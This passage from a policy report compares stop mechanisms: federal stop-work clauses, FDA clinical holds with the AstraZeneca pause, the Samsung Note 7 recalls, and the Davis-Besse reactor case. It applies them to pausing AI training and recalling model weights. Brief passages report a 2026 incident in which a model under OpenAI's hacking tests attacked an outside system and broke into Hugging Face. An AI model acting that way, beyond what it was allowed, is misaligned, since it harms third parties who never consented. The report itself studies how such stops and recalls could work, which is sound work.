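Developers may also have to inform their investors. A company with shares on a US stock exchange must report certain events within four business days, including the end of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business and a cyberattack that materially affects the company. A training pause is not on that list, but the company could still have to disclose one if it made earlier statements misleading, such as a release date that investors were relying on. In a privately held company, investors' rights to information depend largely on the agreements they signed. Lenders and chip suppliers may have negotiated similar rights, so a developer that wants to stop within hours needs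 to know in advance whom it must tell and whether it needs anyone's consent.

### A contract term that allocates the cost in advance

US federal contracts often include a clause that lets the official in charge of the contract order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days. The contractor must comply immediately and take all reasonable steps to keep its costs down. The clause, *Stop-Work Order* (1989), is number 52.242-15 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules.

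Before the 90 days are over, the official must either cancel the order or terminate the work it covers, unless the contractor agrees to a longer stop. If the official cancels the order or lets it expire, the contractor resumes work, and the government adjusts the price, the delivery schedule or both to reflect any extra cost or time the stop caused. The contractor normally has 30 days after the stop ends to request the adjustment. If the government terminates the work, it allows reasonable costs resulting from the stop, even when the reason for termination is the contractor's failure to perform.

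The clause settles who pays for a stop, so the two sides can argue about the amount afterwards without delaying the stop. It also limits how long the contractor must wait in uncertainty. Under FAR's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, canceling an order so that work can restart requires the same approvals as issuing it.

An AI developer could negotiate something similar with the companies that rent it chips. The developer would have the right to stop using some of the chips for a limited period on safety grounds. The supplier would have to try to rent them to somebody else, and the developer would pay whatever reasonable costs remained. At the prices assumed above, leaving 100,000 chips idle for the full 90 days would cost $432 million to $648 million, so recovering even part of that would be valuable. The supplier would probably charge for accepting this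 risk, and might worry that the developer would cite safety when it had more chips than it needed. Requiring a written finding from the developer's safety team or an outside reviewer would make this kind of misuse harder.

Contracts with customers would need a different clause, because the federal clause lets only the buyer order a stop, and in these contracts the developer is the seller. The developer could reserve the right to withdraw a dangerous model without notice and, in exchange, promise customers a fallback model or a refund for service they had paid for but not used.

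## Drug trials: the clinical hold and the AstraZeneca vaccine pause of 2020

The stop-work clause in US federal contracts mainly determines who pays for a stop. US drug regulation has a more detailed procedure for stopping experiments that may hurt people. A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a planned drug trial or suspend one already under way. The rule dates from 1987 and is section 312.42 of Title 21 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

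The FDA can give this order because a trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, needs the agency's permission to test an unapproved drug on people. The sponsor files an investigational new drug application and may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a hold.

### Grounds for a hold, and how often the FDA uses them

Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in a small group. The FDA can place one on clinical hold if it would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks. If the trial is for a life-threatening disease, the FDA can also hold it for excluding men or women only because the drug might affect their fertility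 or future children.

Phases 2 and 3 test in larger groups whether the drug works. All the same grounds for a hold apply, and the FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives, since participants would be taking a risk for nothing.

The FDA can place a trial on hold because information is missing, without showing that the drug is dangerous. Many holds are of this kind. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's main drug center received 1,410 new applications and placed 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reasons involved the drug's chemistry and manufacturing, followed by the design of the trial, then the results of animal tests. More than half of the 125 applications became active within a year.

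The examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include a drug with impurities that nobody has properly identified, and a plan to dose all the volunteers at once with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. Dosing them one after another would let the investigators stop after the first bad reaction.

Holds seem to have become more common since then. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, cites a Wall Street Journal count of 747 holds in 2022, up from a yearly average of 557 between 2011 and 2016 and 664 over the next five years. Part of the rise reflects a growing number of applications, but between 2014 and 2021 holds grew by 66 percent and applications by only 43 percent. These totals are much higher than the 2013 figure, probably because they include trials already under way. The FDA placed holds on 75 of the 956 cancer drugs whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017, or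 about 8 percent. Two thirds of those holds came before the first trial had begun.

### From the order to the restart

Before imposing a clinical hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. In guidance from 2000, the FDA wrote that most potential holds are resolved this way. If the attempt fails, the agency can order the hold by phone, naming the trials it covers and briefly explaining why. The director of the division that reviews the drug makes the decision. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at its main drug center, directors cannot delegate it to anyone more junior.

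During a clinical hold, the sponsor may not start any new participant on the drug. Patients already taking it should come off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety, since stopping a treatment suddenly can also do harm.

A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold lets some trials, or parts of one, go ahead. OncLive, a cancer news site, reported that the FDA imposed a partial hold on a trial of emavusertib, a leukemia drug developed by Curis. Curis could not enroll new patients, but patients who were benefiting could keep taking the drug at doses of up to 300 milligrams twice a day. The FDA also asked for more data on a toxic effect and on how to set the dose for the next phase.

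Within 30 days of the order, the FDA must send the sponsor a letter with its reasons. The agency's manuals require the letter to include the steps the sponsor should take. The sponsor then submits a "complete response", which has to address every problem in the letter. The FDA has 30 days to reply, but that period does not start if the response leaves out a problem. The agency can keep the hold, lift it, or replace a full hold with a partial one.

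A trial on clinical hold stays stopped if the FDA misses its own deadline. This is the opposite of the rule for new applications, where the sponsor may begin if the FDA does not respond within 30 days. A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, but cannot restart the trial in the meantime.

If all the trials under an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive. The sponsor then has to return or dispose of its stocks of the drug. To resume, it must submit a new plan and wait up to 30 days. The FDA may terminate an application after five years of inactivity. It can also terminate one immediately, and offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards, if continuing would pose an immediate and substantial danger to health.

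### The AstraZeneca pause

On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford stopped giving their experimental COVID-19 vaccine in all their trials worldwide because a volunteer in Britain had fallen ill. An AstraZeneca spokesman said four days later that her symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis, a rare inflammation of the spinal cord (ClickOnDetroit). The study had already stopped for several days in July, after another vaccinated volunteer developed neurological symptoms that turned out to come from undiagnosed multiple sclerosis.

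| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | First pause, lasting several days |
| September 6 | Vaccination stops in all trials |
| September 8 | The pause becomes public |
| September 12 | Britain resumes |
| September 15 | South Africa resumes |
| October 23 | The FDA authorizes the US trial to resume |

Sources disagree about when the trials restarted in Britain and South Africa. Fortune (2020) gave September 13 for both countries, as well as for Brazil and India. But AstraZeneca announced the British restart on September 12, and Bloomberg News' *AstraZeneca’s U.S. Trial Remains on Hold Pending Review by FDA* (2020) dated the South African restart to September 15.

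Either the sponsors or a regulator could have stopped the trials, and the sponsors acted first. AstraZeneca's *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial* describes the pause as voluntary. No regulator had ordered it, but the company also said at the time that such a pause "has to happen" whenever a participant has a potentially unexplained illness, as The BMJ reported. A single illness that the vaccine might have caused was therefore enough to trigger the pause. Such a sensitive trigger makes pauses frequent, and Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical charity Wellcome, told reporters that it was very unusual for a vaccine trial to go through without one.

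### The independent safety board

Large trials often have a data and safety monitoring board. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* defines this as an expert committee, independent of the sponsor, that regularly reviews the accumulating data, and explains that its members usually include physicians and at least one statistician. Participants generally do not know whether they received the vaccine or a substitute, and often the staff do not either. Ideally, only the board sees the results for each group during the trial, and it can use them to check whether an illness is more common among vaccinated people.

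*Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) reports that the trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa shared one board. Its members could therefore look for similar cases in all three countries. A separate committee of neurologists examined the suspected cases of transverse myelitis.

A board of this kind has little formal power. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls its role "purely advisory" and leaves ultimate responsibility with the investigators and the sponsor. But Fortune (2020) reported that AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said publicly that an independent board would decide whether and when to resume. That statement would have made it hard for the company to overrule the board. *ACTIV trials*, an account of US trials of COVID-19 treatments, mentions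 that some regulators doubted whether a board could adequately weigh a drug's benefits and risks during a trial.

### What continued, and who knew

The pause applied to giving doses. Volunteers due for a second dose had to wait, but all routine follow-up appointments went ahead, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). Volunteers could also phone a study doctor at any hour. Stopping follow-up too would have made it harder to find out whether anyone else was developing the same illness.

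AstraZeneca handled public communication less well. It confirmed the pause on the evening of September 8, and WHYY's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine study paused after one illness* credits the health news site STAT with reporting it first. The company had not volunteered news of either the July or the September pause. Soriot then told investors on a call that the woman's symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis. SouthGATV's *Internal AstraZeneca safety report sheds light on neurological condition* reports that, after the resulting headlines, the company denied that it had confirmed a diagnosis and said an independent safety committee would establish one.

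### Why Britain restarted six weeks before the United States

The British review took less than a week. According to AstraZeneca's statement *COVID-19 Vaccine AZD1222 Clinical Trials Resumed in the UK* (2020), the review committee advised the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that the trials were safe to resume, and the MHRA agreed.

The reviewers had found no clear evidence that the vaccine caused the illness, but they had not ruled it out. Britain had resumed vaccination because the remaining risk was judged acceptable. Months later, Voysey and colleagues still listed one case of transverse myelitis, which began 14 days after a second dose, as possibly related to the vaccine. This was almost certainly the September case, because the only other vaccinated volunteer with suspected transverse myelitis was the one with multiple sclerosis. The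 neurologists thought the most likely diagnosis was damage of unknown cause to a short section of the spinal cord.

The FDA took longer to reach the same judgment. AstraZeneca's US trial, which was to enroll 30,000 people, had been running for only about a week, and the illness had occurred in a different trial of the same vaccine. According to unnamed sources in The Business Standard's *FDA widens US safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine*, the agency wanted to know whether similar side effects had appeared with other vaccines Oxford had designed, which used the same modified chimpanzee virus to carry their contents into the body. The sources also said the data arrived in a different format from the one the FDA required. The agency declined to comment.

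The FDA cleared the restart on October 23, 47 days after the pause began and 41 days after Britain resumed. Medical Xpress' *Clinical trial for AstraZeneca/Oxford Covid-19 vaccine has resumed in US* (2020) reported that the United States was by then the only country where the trial was still suspended. The delay had cast doubt on AstraZeneca's plan to have the vaccine ready for US approval by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2020).

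A sponsor that pauses its own trial may lose the power to end the pause. *SOPP 8201* (2026), the current procedure at the FDA center that regulates vaccines, lets staff impose a hold as soon as a sponsor reports a safety stop, without first trying to resolve the problem. Only the FDA can then lift the hold. In its statements, AstraZeneca mentioned only a voluntary pause, but Fierce Biotech called the US stop a clinical hold, and the company did wait for the FDA's authorization.

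The longer US review found no reason to abandon the vaccine. In the British, Brazilian and South African trials, 79 people who received it had serious medical problems of any kind, compared with 89 in the similarly sized comparison group. But the FDA did not have those final figures in September, and waiting posed less of a safety risk for a trial that had barely started.

### Comparison with a model in training

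An AI developer could adopt the partial hold with few changes. Just as the FDA can stop new enrollment while existing patients continue treatment, a developer can stop one training run while others continue. OpenAI's workload-by-workload restart in August 2026 was similar to lifting a series of partial holds, except that the company reviewed its own work.

Like a drug trial's sponsor, an AI developer that pauses also has a duty to people already exposed. If the model is in use, the developer should keep watching for harm and avoid cutting off customers who would be worse off without it. If the model has attacked an outside system, the developer should warn the system's owner and keep helping them, much as a sponsor should follow up with vaccinated volunteers.

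Written restart conditions would be the easiest part to copy. Even without a new law, a developer could write down, within 30 days of a pause, each problem and what would resolve it, and keep the work stopped until somebody has reviewed the evidence. It could also have an independent board do that review and publicly promise to follow the board's advice.

Without a regulator, though, an AI developer could still change its mind about pausing. A clinical hold works because the sponsor needs permission to run the trial, and the FDA can suspend that permission. US AI developers need no such permission to train a model. AstraZeneca had to wait for the FDA even after other regulators had cleared a restart, whereas an AI developer with only an advisory board could ignore the board and resume.

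Trials also have a known population. By November 2020, the Oxford team had enrolled 23,848 volunteers whom it could contact, and the comparison group showed how often serious illnesses occurred without the vaccine. The people a model might harm during training have not volunteered, and the developer has no list of them to follow up. Hugging Face did not know that it was exposed to OpenAI's test until the model had broken in. The developer also usually has no comparison group to show whether an incident was a fluke.

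A vaccine is also one defined product, although its dose can be difficult to measure. Some British volunteers received about half the intended first dose because two methods of measuring the vaccine gave different results, and the team corrected the dose with the regulator's approval without pausing enrollment. A model in training, by contrast, changes with every update to its weights. The results of safety tests on a paused checkpoint may no longer apply to the model after another week of training, so the developer would have to repeat the tests as the run continued.

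## Product recalls: the Samsung Galaxy Note 7

A recall, unlike most clinical holds on drugs, begins after a company has sold a dangerous product. The company then has to get the product back from owners who may not have heard of the danger or may not want to give it up. In 2016, Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because the batteries could catch fire. It gave many owners a new Note 7, but within weeks it had to recall the replacements because some of them caught fire too.

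### The steps of a recall

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household goods. The steps below come from the CPSC's *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021).

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Report | Informs the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may be dangerous |
| Stop sale | Halts production and shipping, and tells every distributor and retailer to stop selling |
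| Quarantine | Moves stock to a marked area, logs what goes in and out, and blocks the product's code at the cash register |
| Trace | Uses production and distribution records to find the affected units, including those in transit |
| Notify | Contacts known owners directly and warns the public, in wording that the CPSC has approved |
| Remedy | Offers a refund, repair or replacement |
| Measure | Reports each month on units returned or corrected, owners notified and new incidents |
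| Dispose | Destroys or repairs the returned units; a CPSC investigator may watch the destruction |

A company must report a serious danger even if it has not found a defect or a cause. If it is unsure whether it has to report, it can investigate first, but normally for no more than 10 working days.

A company needs more evidence to put a corrected product on sale. CPSC staff evaluate any proposed repair or replacement before the company announces the recall, and the CPSC's *Recall Checklist* includes testing the repair or replacement. The agency also recommends a new model number so shops and owners can tell the corrected product from the recalled one.

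Samsung used the CPSC's fast-track program for both Note 7 recalls. A company in this program stops sales immediately, and in return the agency's staff skip their usual preliminary ruling on whether the product is a substantial hazard. They still have to assess the company's proposed remedy.

### The first recall

Samsung launched the Note 7 in August 2016. It later announced that it would stop sales and replace phones, saying in the same statement that it knew of 35 cases worldwide as of September 1. The recall covered 2.5 million phones, according to *Samsung Discontinues the Galaxy Note 7 Over Fire Concerns* (Toh, 2016).

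Samsung asked hundreds of employees to diagnose the problem quickly, but none of them could get a phone to explode, according to The New York Times' *Why Samsung Abandoned Its Popular Phone, the Galaxy Note 7* (2016). The company nevertheless told regulators that the battery was slightly too big for its compartment, which pinched it and caused a short circuit (PropertyCasualty360, 2016).

At first, Samsung ran the US recall without the CPSC, so shops could still legally sell the phones and passengers could still take them on planes (Consumerist, *The Inside Story Of How Samsung Botched The Galaxy Note 7 Recall*, 2016). By September 9, the two were working together, and the CPSC (2016) urged owners to switch their phones off. It had not yet decided whether a new Note 7 was an acceptable replacement, but it approved one on September 15.

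The official recall of September 15 covered about 1 million phones in the United States. Owners could choose a new Note 7 with a different battery, another Samsung phone or a refund. More than 500,000 of the new Note 7s were ready for exchange on September 21, 19 days after Samsung stopped sales. TechRadar's *Samsung Galaxy Note 7 replacements are arriving in US stores* reported that 90 percent of customers taking part chose another Note 7.

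Samsung could tell an old phone from a new one by its IMEI, a number unique to each phone, which owners could enter on a website. Samsung also sent out a software update that gave the new phones a green battery icon (Samsung, 2016). On the recalled phones, an update displayed a warning every time the owner switched the phone on or charged it.

### Fires in the replacement phones

Reports of fires in the new phones soon followed. Phone carriers and retailers stopped selling the Note 7 and offering it as a replacement. Kaye (2016) praised that decision on October 10 in *Press Statement From Chairman Elliot F. Kaye Regarding CPSC's Investigation*. Samsung suspended all sales and exchanges the same day, 19 days after the new phones had reached US shops. On October 11, it ended production for good because it could not identify the root cause, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's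 *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016).

The CPSC's two recall notices, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) and *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), give these figures for the United States:

| | First recall | Second recall |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 15 | October 13 |
| Phones | About 1 million | About 1.9 million, including the first million |
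| Reports of overheating | 92 | 96 |
| Reports of burns | 26 | 13 |
| Reports of property damage | 55 | 47 |

The figures in the two recall notices are inconsistent. The second notice lists 23 new reports of overheating since September 15, which should have brought the total to 115, and its number of burns is half that in the first notice. Samsung may have ruled out some of the earlier reports, but the second notice includes no explanation for the difference.

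The second recall applied to every Note 7, regardless of serial number. It included phones with the green battery icon, which Samsung had introduced to show that a phone was safe.

On September 8, aviation authorities advised passengers not to switch on or charge a Note 7 on board. From noon on October 15, the Department of Transportation banned the phone from US flights, even if it was switched off. Airlines had to warn passengers before boarding and turn away anyone carrying a Note 7. Violators risked a fine of up to $179,933 a day and possibly prison. The ban also covered air cargo, which complicated returns, and the government gave Samsung a special permit to ship the recalled phones by ground (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DOT Bans All Samsung Galaxy Note7 Phones from Airplanes*, 2016).

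### Recovering the last phones

On December 9, Samsung announced that US owners had returned more than 93 percent of the phones. To recover the rest, it prepared an update that would stop them from charging or working as phones. Carriers had to deliver the update, and each chose its own date. T-Mobile planned to send it on December 27, AT&T on January 5 and Sprint on January 8, according to Android Authority.

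The update that disabled the phones reduced the risk of fire but could have left somebody unable to call an ambulance. Verizon, the largest carrier, initially refused to release it because of the "added risks" to owners who had no other phone (Scroll.in). Verizon changed its mind within a week but held the update back until January 5 so that customers could reach their families and emergency services over the holidays (Verizon, 2016).

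By January 24, 2017, the US response rate had reached 97 percent. *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017) contrasted this with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" response to many of the roughly 400 recalls that the CPSC announces each year. Worldwide, owners had returned more than 96 percent of the 3 million phones sold, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. Up to 120,000 phones remained unreturned, perhaps 57,000 of them in the United States.

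Samsung put the direct cost of ending Note 7 sales at 2.6 trillion won ($2.3 billion), The Korea Times (2016) reported. The company expected to lose about 3.5 trillion won more in profit over the next two quarters because it could no longer sell the phone. The total came to 6.1 trillion won, or $5.2 billion (Fortune, 2017), more than half of it from lost sales.

### Two batteries with different faults

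Samsung announced the cause on January 23, 2017, more than three months after it scrapped the phone. About 700 engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Samsung had also hired outside experts, including the engineering firm Exponent, whose findings appear in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017).

The original phones and the replacements had batteries from different manufacturers, and each battery had a different fault. In the original phones' batteries, the pouch around the cell was too small for the electrodes inside it. This damaged one corner of the negative electrode in every cell that Samsung and Exponent examined, which could lead to a short circuit. Samsung's early explanation was therefore partly right, since there was too little space, but the problem was inside the battery itself.

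In the second battery, poor welding left sharp bumps on a metal tab attached to the positive electrode. Electrodes swell and shrink as a battery charges and discharges, and this movement pushed the bumps into the negative electrode opposite. Some cells also lacked the protective tape meant to cover the tab. MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7's Fiery End* (2017) describes the replacement batteries as hastily built.

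Samsung's main mistake was to resume sales before it understood what caused the fires. It had a plausible theory and batteries from another manufacturer, but its engineers had not reproduced the failure, so they could not show that the new phones were free of it.

Even a complete explanation of the first fault would not have revealed the second. When Exponent first examined the second manufacturer's cells, it found nothing wrong. The welding defect appeared only in cells made later. To catch it, Samsung would have had to keep testing batteries from the line supplying the replacements.

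Samsung had a reason to hurry, since people were still using the faulty phones and an identical replacement made them easier to give up. But it could have offered only refunds and other models, as it did in the second recall. With help from the flight ban and the update that disabled the phones, that recall recovered nearly all of them.

The CPSC's approval of the replacement did not prevent the mistake either. Kaye later pointed out that Samsung had assigned more people to its investigation than the agency employed. A regulator in that position depends largely on the company's own account of what went wrong.

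OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it resumed its hacking tests after two days, having repaired only the flaws it knew about. A developer that retrains a model to remove a dangerous behavior takes the same risk Samsung took with its second battery, because the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. The developer needs to explain the original failure and then test the exact version it plans to run.

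### What a recall would mean for a model

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it far more quickly than Samsung could recover its phones. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and users had nothing to return. The closest equivalent for the Note 7 was the disabling update, which Samsung released more than three months after it first stopped sales.

Cloud companies that run a developer's model on their own machines are in a similar position to the phone carriers. They control the last step of a withdrawal and may want to delay it to protect their customers, as Verizon did. They can also act before the developer does, as the carriers did in October. A developer can settle some of this in advance by agreeing with each cloud company on how quickly that company must stop serving a model and who can grant a delay.

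Weights that the public has downloaded are more like phones already sold, except that somebody who gives up one copy may have kept another.

Tracing depends on records that a company makes before anything goes wrong. Samsung had serial numbers. The equivalent for model weights would be a register of every copy, showing which checkpoint it is, where it is stored and who can load it. A developer could identify identical files by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But the hash changes if anyone trains the model further or converts it to another format, so the register would also have to record which model each version came from. With such a register, OpenAI might have found another checkpoint earlier than it did in July 2026.

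The developer could then measure recovery as the share of registered copies that staff or partners have confirmed as deleted or locked. If they had confirmed 194 of 200 copies, the recovery rate would be 97 percent, the same as for the Note 7 in the United States. That rate would be much worse for weights than for phones, because an unreturned phone could start a fire only where it was, while anyone with one of the six remaining copies could duplicate it and run the model on as many machines as they could afford. The number of copies still missing, and who can reach them, therefore matters more than the percentage.

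The percentage would also exclude any copy that was never registered, such as a stolen one. If the developer had published the weights, it would not know how many copies existed. Download counts would not give the total, because one person may download the file several times and another may share a single download with thousands of people.

It is also difficult to prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. A CPSC investigator can watch a machine crush recalled phones and count them. A cloud partner can provide deletion logs and a signed statement, but these cover only the copies it knows about. The developer would have more control if partners stored the weights only in encrypted form and had to request the key from the developer each time they loaded the model. The developer could then disable every copy still encrypted, including forgotten backups, by refusing to provide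 the key.

The CPSC also recommends that companies rehearse recalls. They can send each site a simulated recall notice for a test product and check that staff block its sale and quarantine it. An AI developer could do the same with a harmless old checkpoint and time how long its teams and partners take to find and disable every copy.

The developer could also hide extra copies to estimate how many a real search would miss. If the searchers found 17 of 20 hidden copies, their success rate would be 85 percent. If they also found 170 ordinary copies, the true number would probably be about 200 (170 ÷ 0.85), with about 30 still missing. This estimate would be too low if the hidden copies were easier to find than the ordinary ones, so the developer would need to put some of them in places that searchers tend to overlook, such as backups and the local disks of idle machines.

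## Nuclear reactors: shutdown rules written in advance and the Davis-Besse restart

A US nuclear reactor's license lists in advance the faults that require a shutdown and how many hours operators have to complete it, whereas Samsung worked out how to withdraw the Note 7 after phones had begun to catch fire. In 2001, these rules did not stop the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while a leak was eating through its steel lid, because nobody had confirmed the leak.

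### How a license specifies a stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. Each license comes with technical specifications. The operating company derives them from its analysis of possible accidents, and the NRC approves them. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that as the limit.

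The federal rule on their contents, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, includes three types of limit that can lead to a shutdown:

| Type of limit | What it sets | What happens | When the reactor may run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Bounds on readings that protect the barriers around radioactive material | The company shuts down, notifies the NRC and investigates the cause | When the NRC authorizes it |
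| Limiting safety system setting | The reading at which automatic protection acts | Equipment corrects the problem before the reading reaches a safety limit | Not specified in this rule |
| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment and performance needed to run safely | The company shuts down or takes a remedy that the specifications permit | When the plant meets the condition again |

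These were the rules in July 2026. In September, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would also apply to existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026).

Limiting conditions cover many faults that are not yet dangerous. Reactors have duplicate safety equipment, and the NRC has explained that the specifications generally require all of it to work. If one of two emergency pumps fails, the other can still cool the reactor, but there would be no emergency pump left if that one failed too. Operators therefore have a fixed time to repair the failed pump before they must change how the plant is running, which may mean shutting it down.

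Specifications can also cover unforeseen situations. One plant's version, in NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, has a clause for circumstances that the other clauses don't cover. It requires operators to proceed immediately to hot shutdown and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless they can correct the problem.

The clause that mattered at Davis-Besse applied to "any pressure boundary leakage", meaning a leak through the metal that holds the reactor's high-pressure water. With such a leak, the plant had to "be in at least hot standby within 6 hours" and reach "cold shutdown within the following 30 hours". Most plants had the same wording, according to the NRC's review of its own failures, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

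Because the clause covers "any" leak, the company cannot argue that a leak is too small to matter. In the first six hours, operators lower the power and stop the chain reaction, which brings the reactor to hot standby, with the water still hot and under pressure. They then have 30 hours to cool the water below about 200°F (93°C), so that it would not boil even if the vessel lost pressure. The clause does not require them to first find the cause, get a manager's approval or consider the cost of lost electricity.

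The clause requires a shutdown only if someone finds the leak. The task force observed that plant staff typically find small leaks of this kind after a shutdown, when they can get close enough to see the residue. The clause is much less useful if operators have to shut down the reactor to find the leak.

### Emergency shutdowns and decay heat

The 36-hour sequence is an orderly shutdown. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, control rods drop into the reactor core within seconds and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Automatic equipment starts a scram when a reading crosses a preset limit. The licensed operators on shift can also start one by hand, without asking a manager.

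Operators avoid unnecessary scrams (rapid emergency shutdowns) because abrupt changes strain the plant. The NRC justified the six-hour limit in another specification as enough time to reach the required state "in an orderly manner". Any shutdown carries some risk because it can disturb the flow of water that removes heat. NRC's *Issue 59* therefore compared the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run when some safety equipment had failed. The result depended largely on how likely a shutdown was to interrupt the water supply.

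A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that release heat as they decay. Immediately after a long run at full power, this decay heat is about 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's full output, and a day later it is about 0.5 percent.

At full power, Davis-Besse's reactor produced roughly 2,770 megawatts of heat. It would still have produced about 180 megawatts just after a shutdown and 14 megawatts the next day. Without cooling, this decay heat can boil away the water and melt the fuel, so pumps, power supplies and trained staff have to keep working after the reactor stops.

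### The draft order to shut down Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse's reactor sits in a steel vessel under a removable lid. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and 69 of them guide the control rods. The water inside contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but corrodes the carbon steel of the lid. A thin stainless steel lining protects the lid from below, but water that leaks through a cracked nozzle can reach the steel from the other side.

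In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, letting water escape faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. In August, the NRC asked the plants most likely to have these cracks to inspect their nozzles by December 31, or explain why it would be safe to wait. The plants had to be shut down for the inspections.

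By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of 12 high-risk plants without an agreed inspection date. Ten had inspected or agreed to meet the deadline, and the NRC had given another until January 19. Inspections had found cracks in all six other operating reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer.

FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor on March 30, 2002. It cited the cost of an extra shutdown, the region's winter electricity supply, a shortage of inspection equipment, and the added radiation inspectors would receive.

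On November 16, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order requiring FirstEnergy to shut down the reactor by December 31 unless the company could provide reasonable assurance that the nozzles had no significant defects. In his covering memo, he called it "unacceptable" to run the reactor any longer without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection.

The NRC never issued the order. Its Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reconstructed the reasons in a December 2002 report. The engineer Vinod Arora later sent that report to the commission with his own criticisms of the plant (*Davis-Besse*, 2013).

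### The compromise

Around November 27, an NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company about the draft order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on February 16 and inspect every nozzle. Until then, it would lower the temperature of the hottest coolant from 605°F to 598°F, do less maintenance on backup safety systems to keep them available, and assign an extra operator to respond to an accident. It said it could not start refueling sooner because the new fuel would not arrive in time.

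The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or proceed with the order, and three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then held a second vote on whether a nozzle breaking off or another serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it was unlikely, and the director accepted FirstEnergy's offer on November 29.

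The second vote made it easier to let the plant run. The draft order had rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the nozzles were sound, but the second vote was only on whether an accident was likely within the next 80 days. A reactor can be in poor condition and still be unlikely to have an accident in that time. The staff also acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles they used for such decisions. They did not give FirstEnergy a written explanation of their reasoning until a year later.

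### The cavity in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, according to an NRC (2002) inspection report. The inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles, nine of them deep enough to leak. One of these nozzles tipped sideways while workers were repairing it, although more than six inches of solid steel should have held it in place.

On March 5, they found the cause, a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that acid had eaten through the steel next to the nozzle. Only the stainless steel lining, which was about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed for that purpose, had been holding back water at 2,150 pounds per square inch. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's audit office, GAO, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

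The NRC had recommended the inspections to find cracked nozzles. One of its engineers told the Inspector General that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen". The task force concluded that the cavity had probably been growing for several years.

### How the pressure to keep running affected the trigger

FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. A single confirmed leak would have required the plant to shut down within 36 hours, but a leak could be confirmed only while the plant was shut down. The NRC could have acted without confirmation, because its rules let it act whenever it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. But the Inspector General found that staff had come to expect "absolute proof" of a problem.

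The deadline was also hard to defend. Staff had chosen December 31 as a practical compromise, mainly because it gave plants time to book scarce inspectors and equipment. FirstEnergy's request forced them to justify the date as a technical limit, and when the commissioners' aides asked why the reactor would be less safe in early January, the staff had no good answer.

Money also affected the decision. Under deregulation, shareholders bore more of the cost of a shutdown, and the NRC had made it a goal to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. The Inspector General concluded that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's losses drove the delay "in large part". NRC officials also worried about a court challenge. Yet FirstEnergy's nuclear president told investigators that if the NRC's technical staff had remained unconvinced that the plant was safe, he would have shut it down before the deadline after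 a phone call from the agency.

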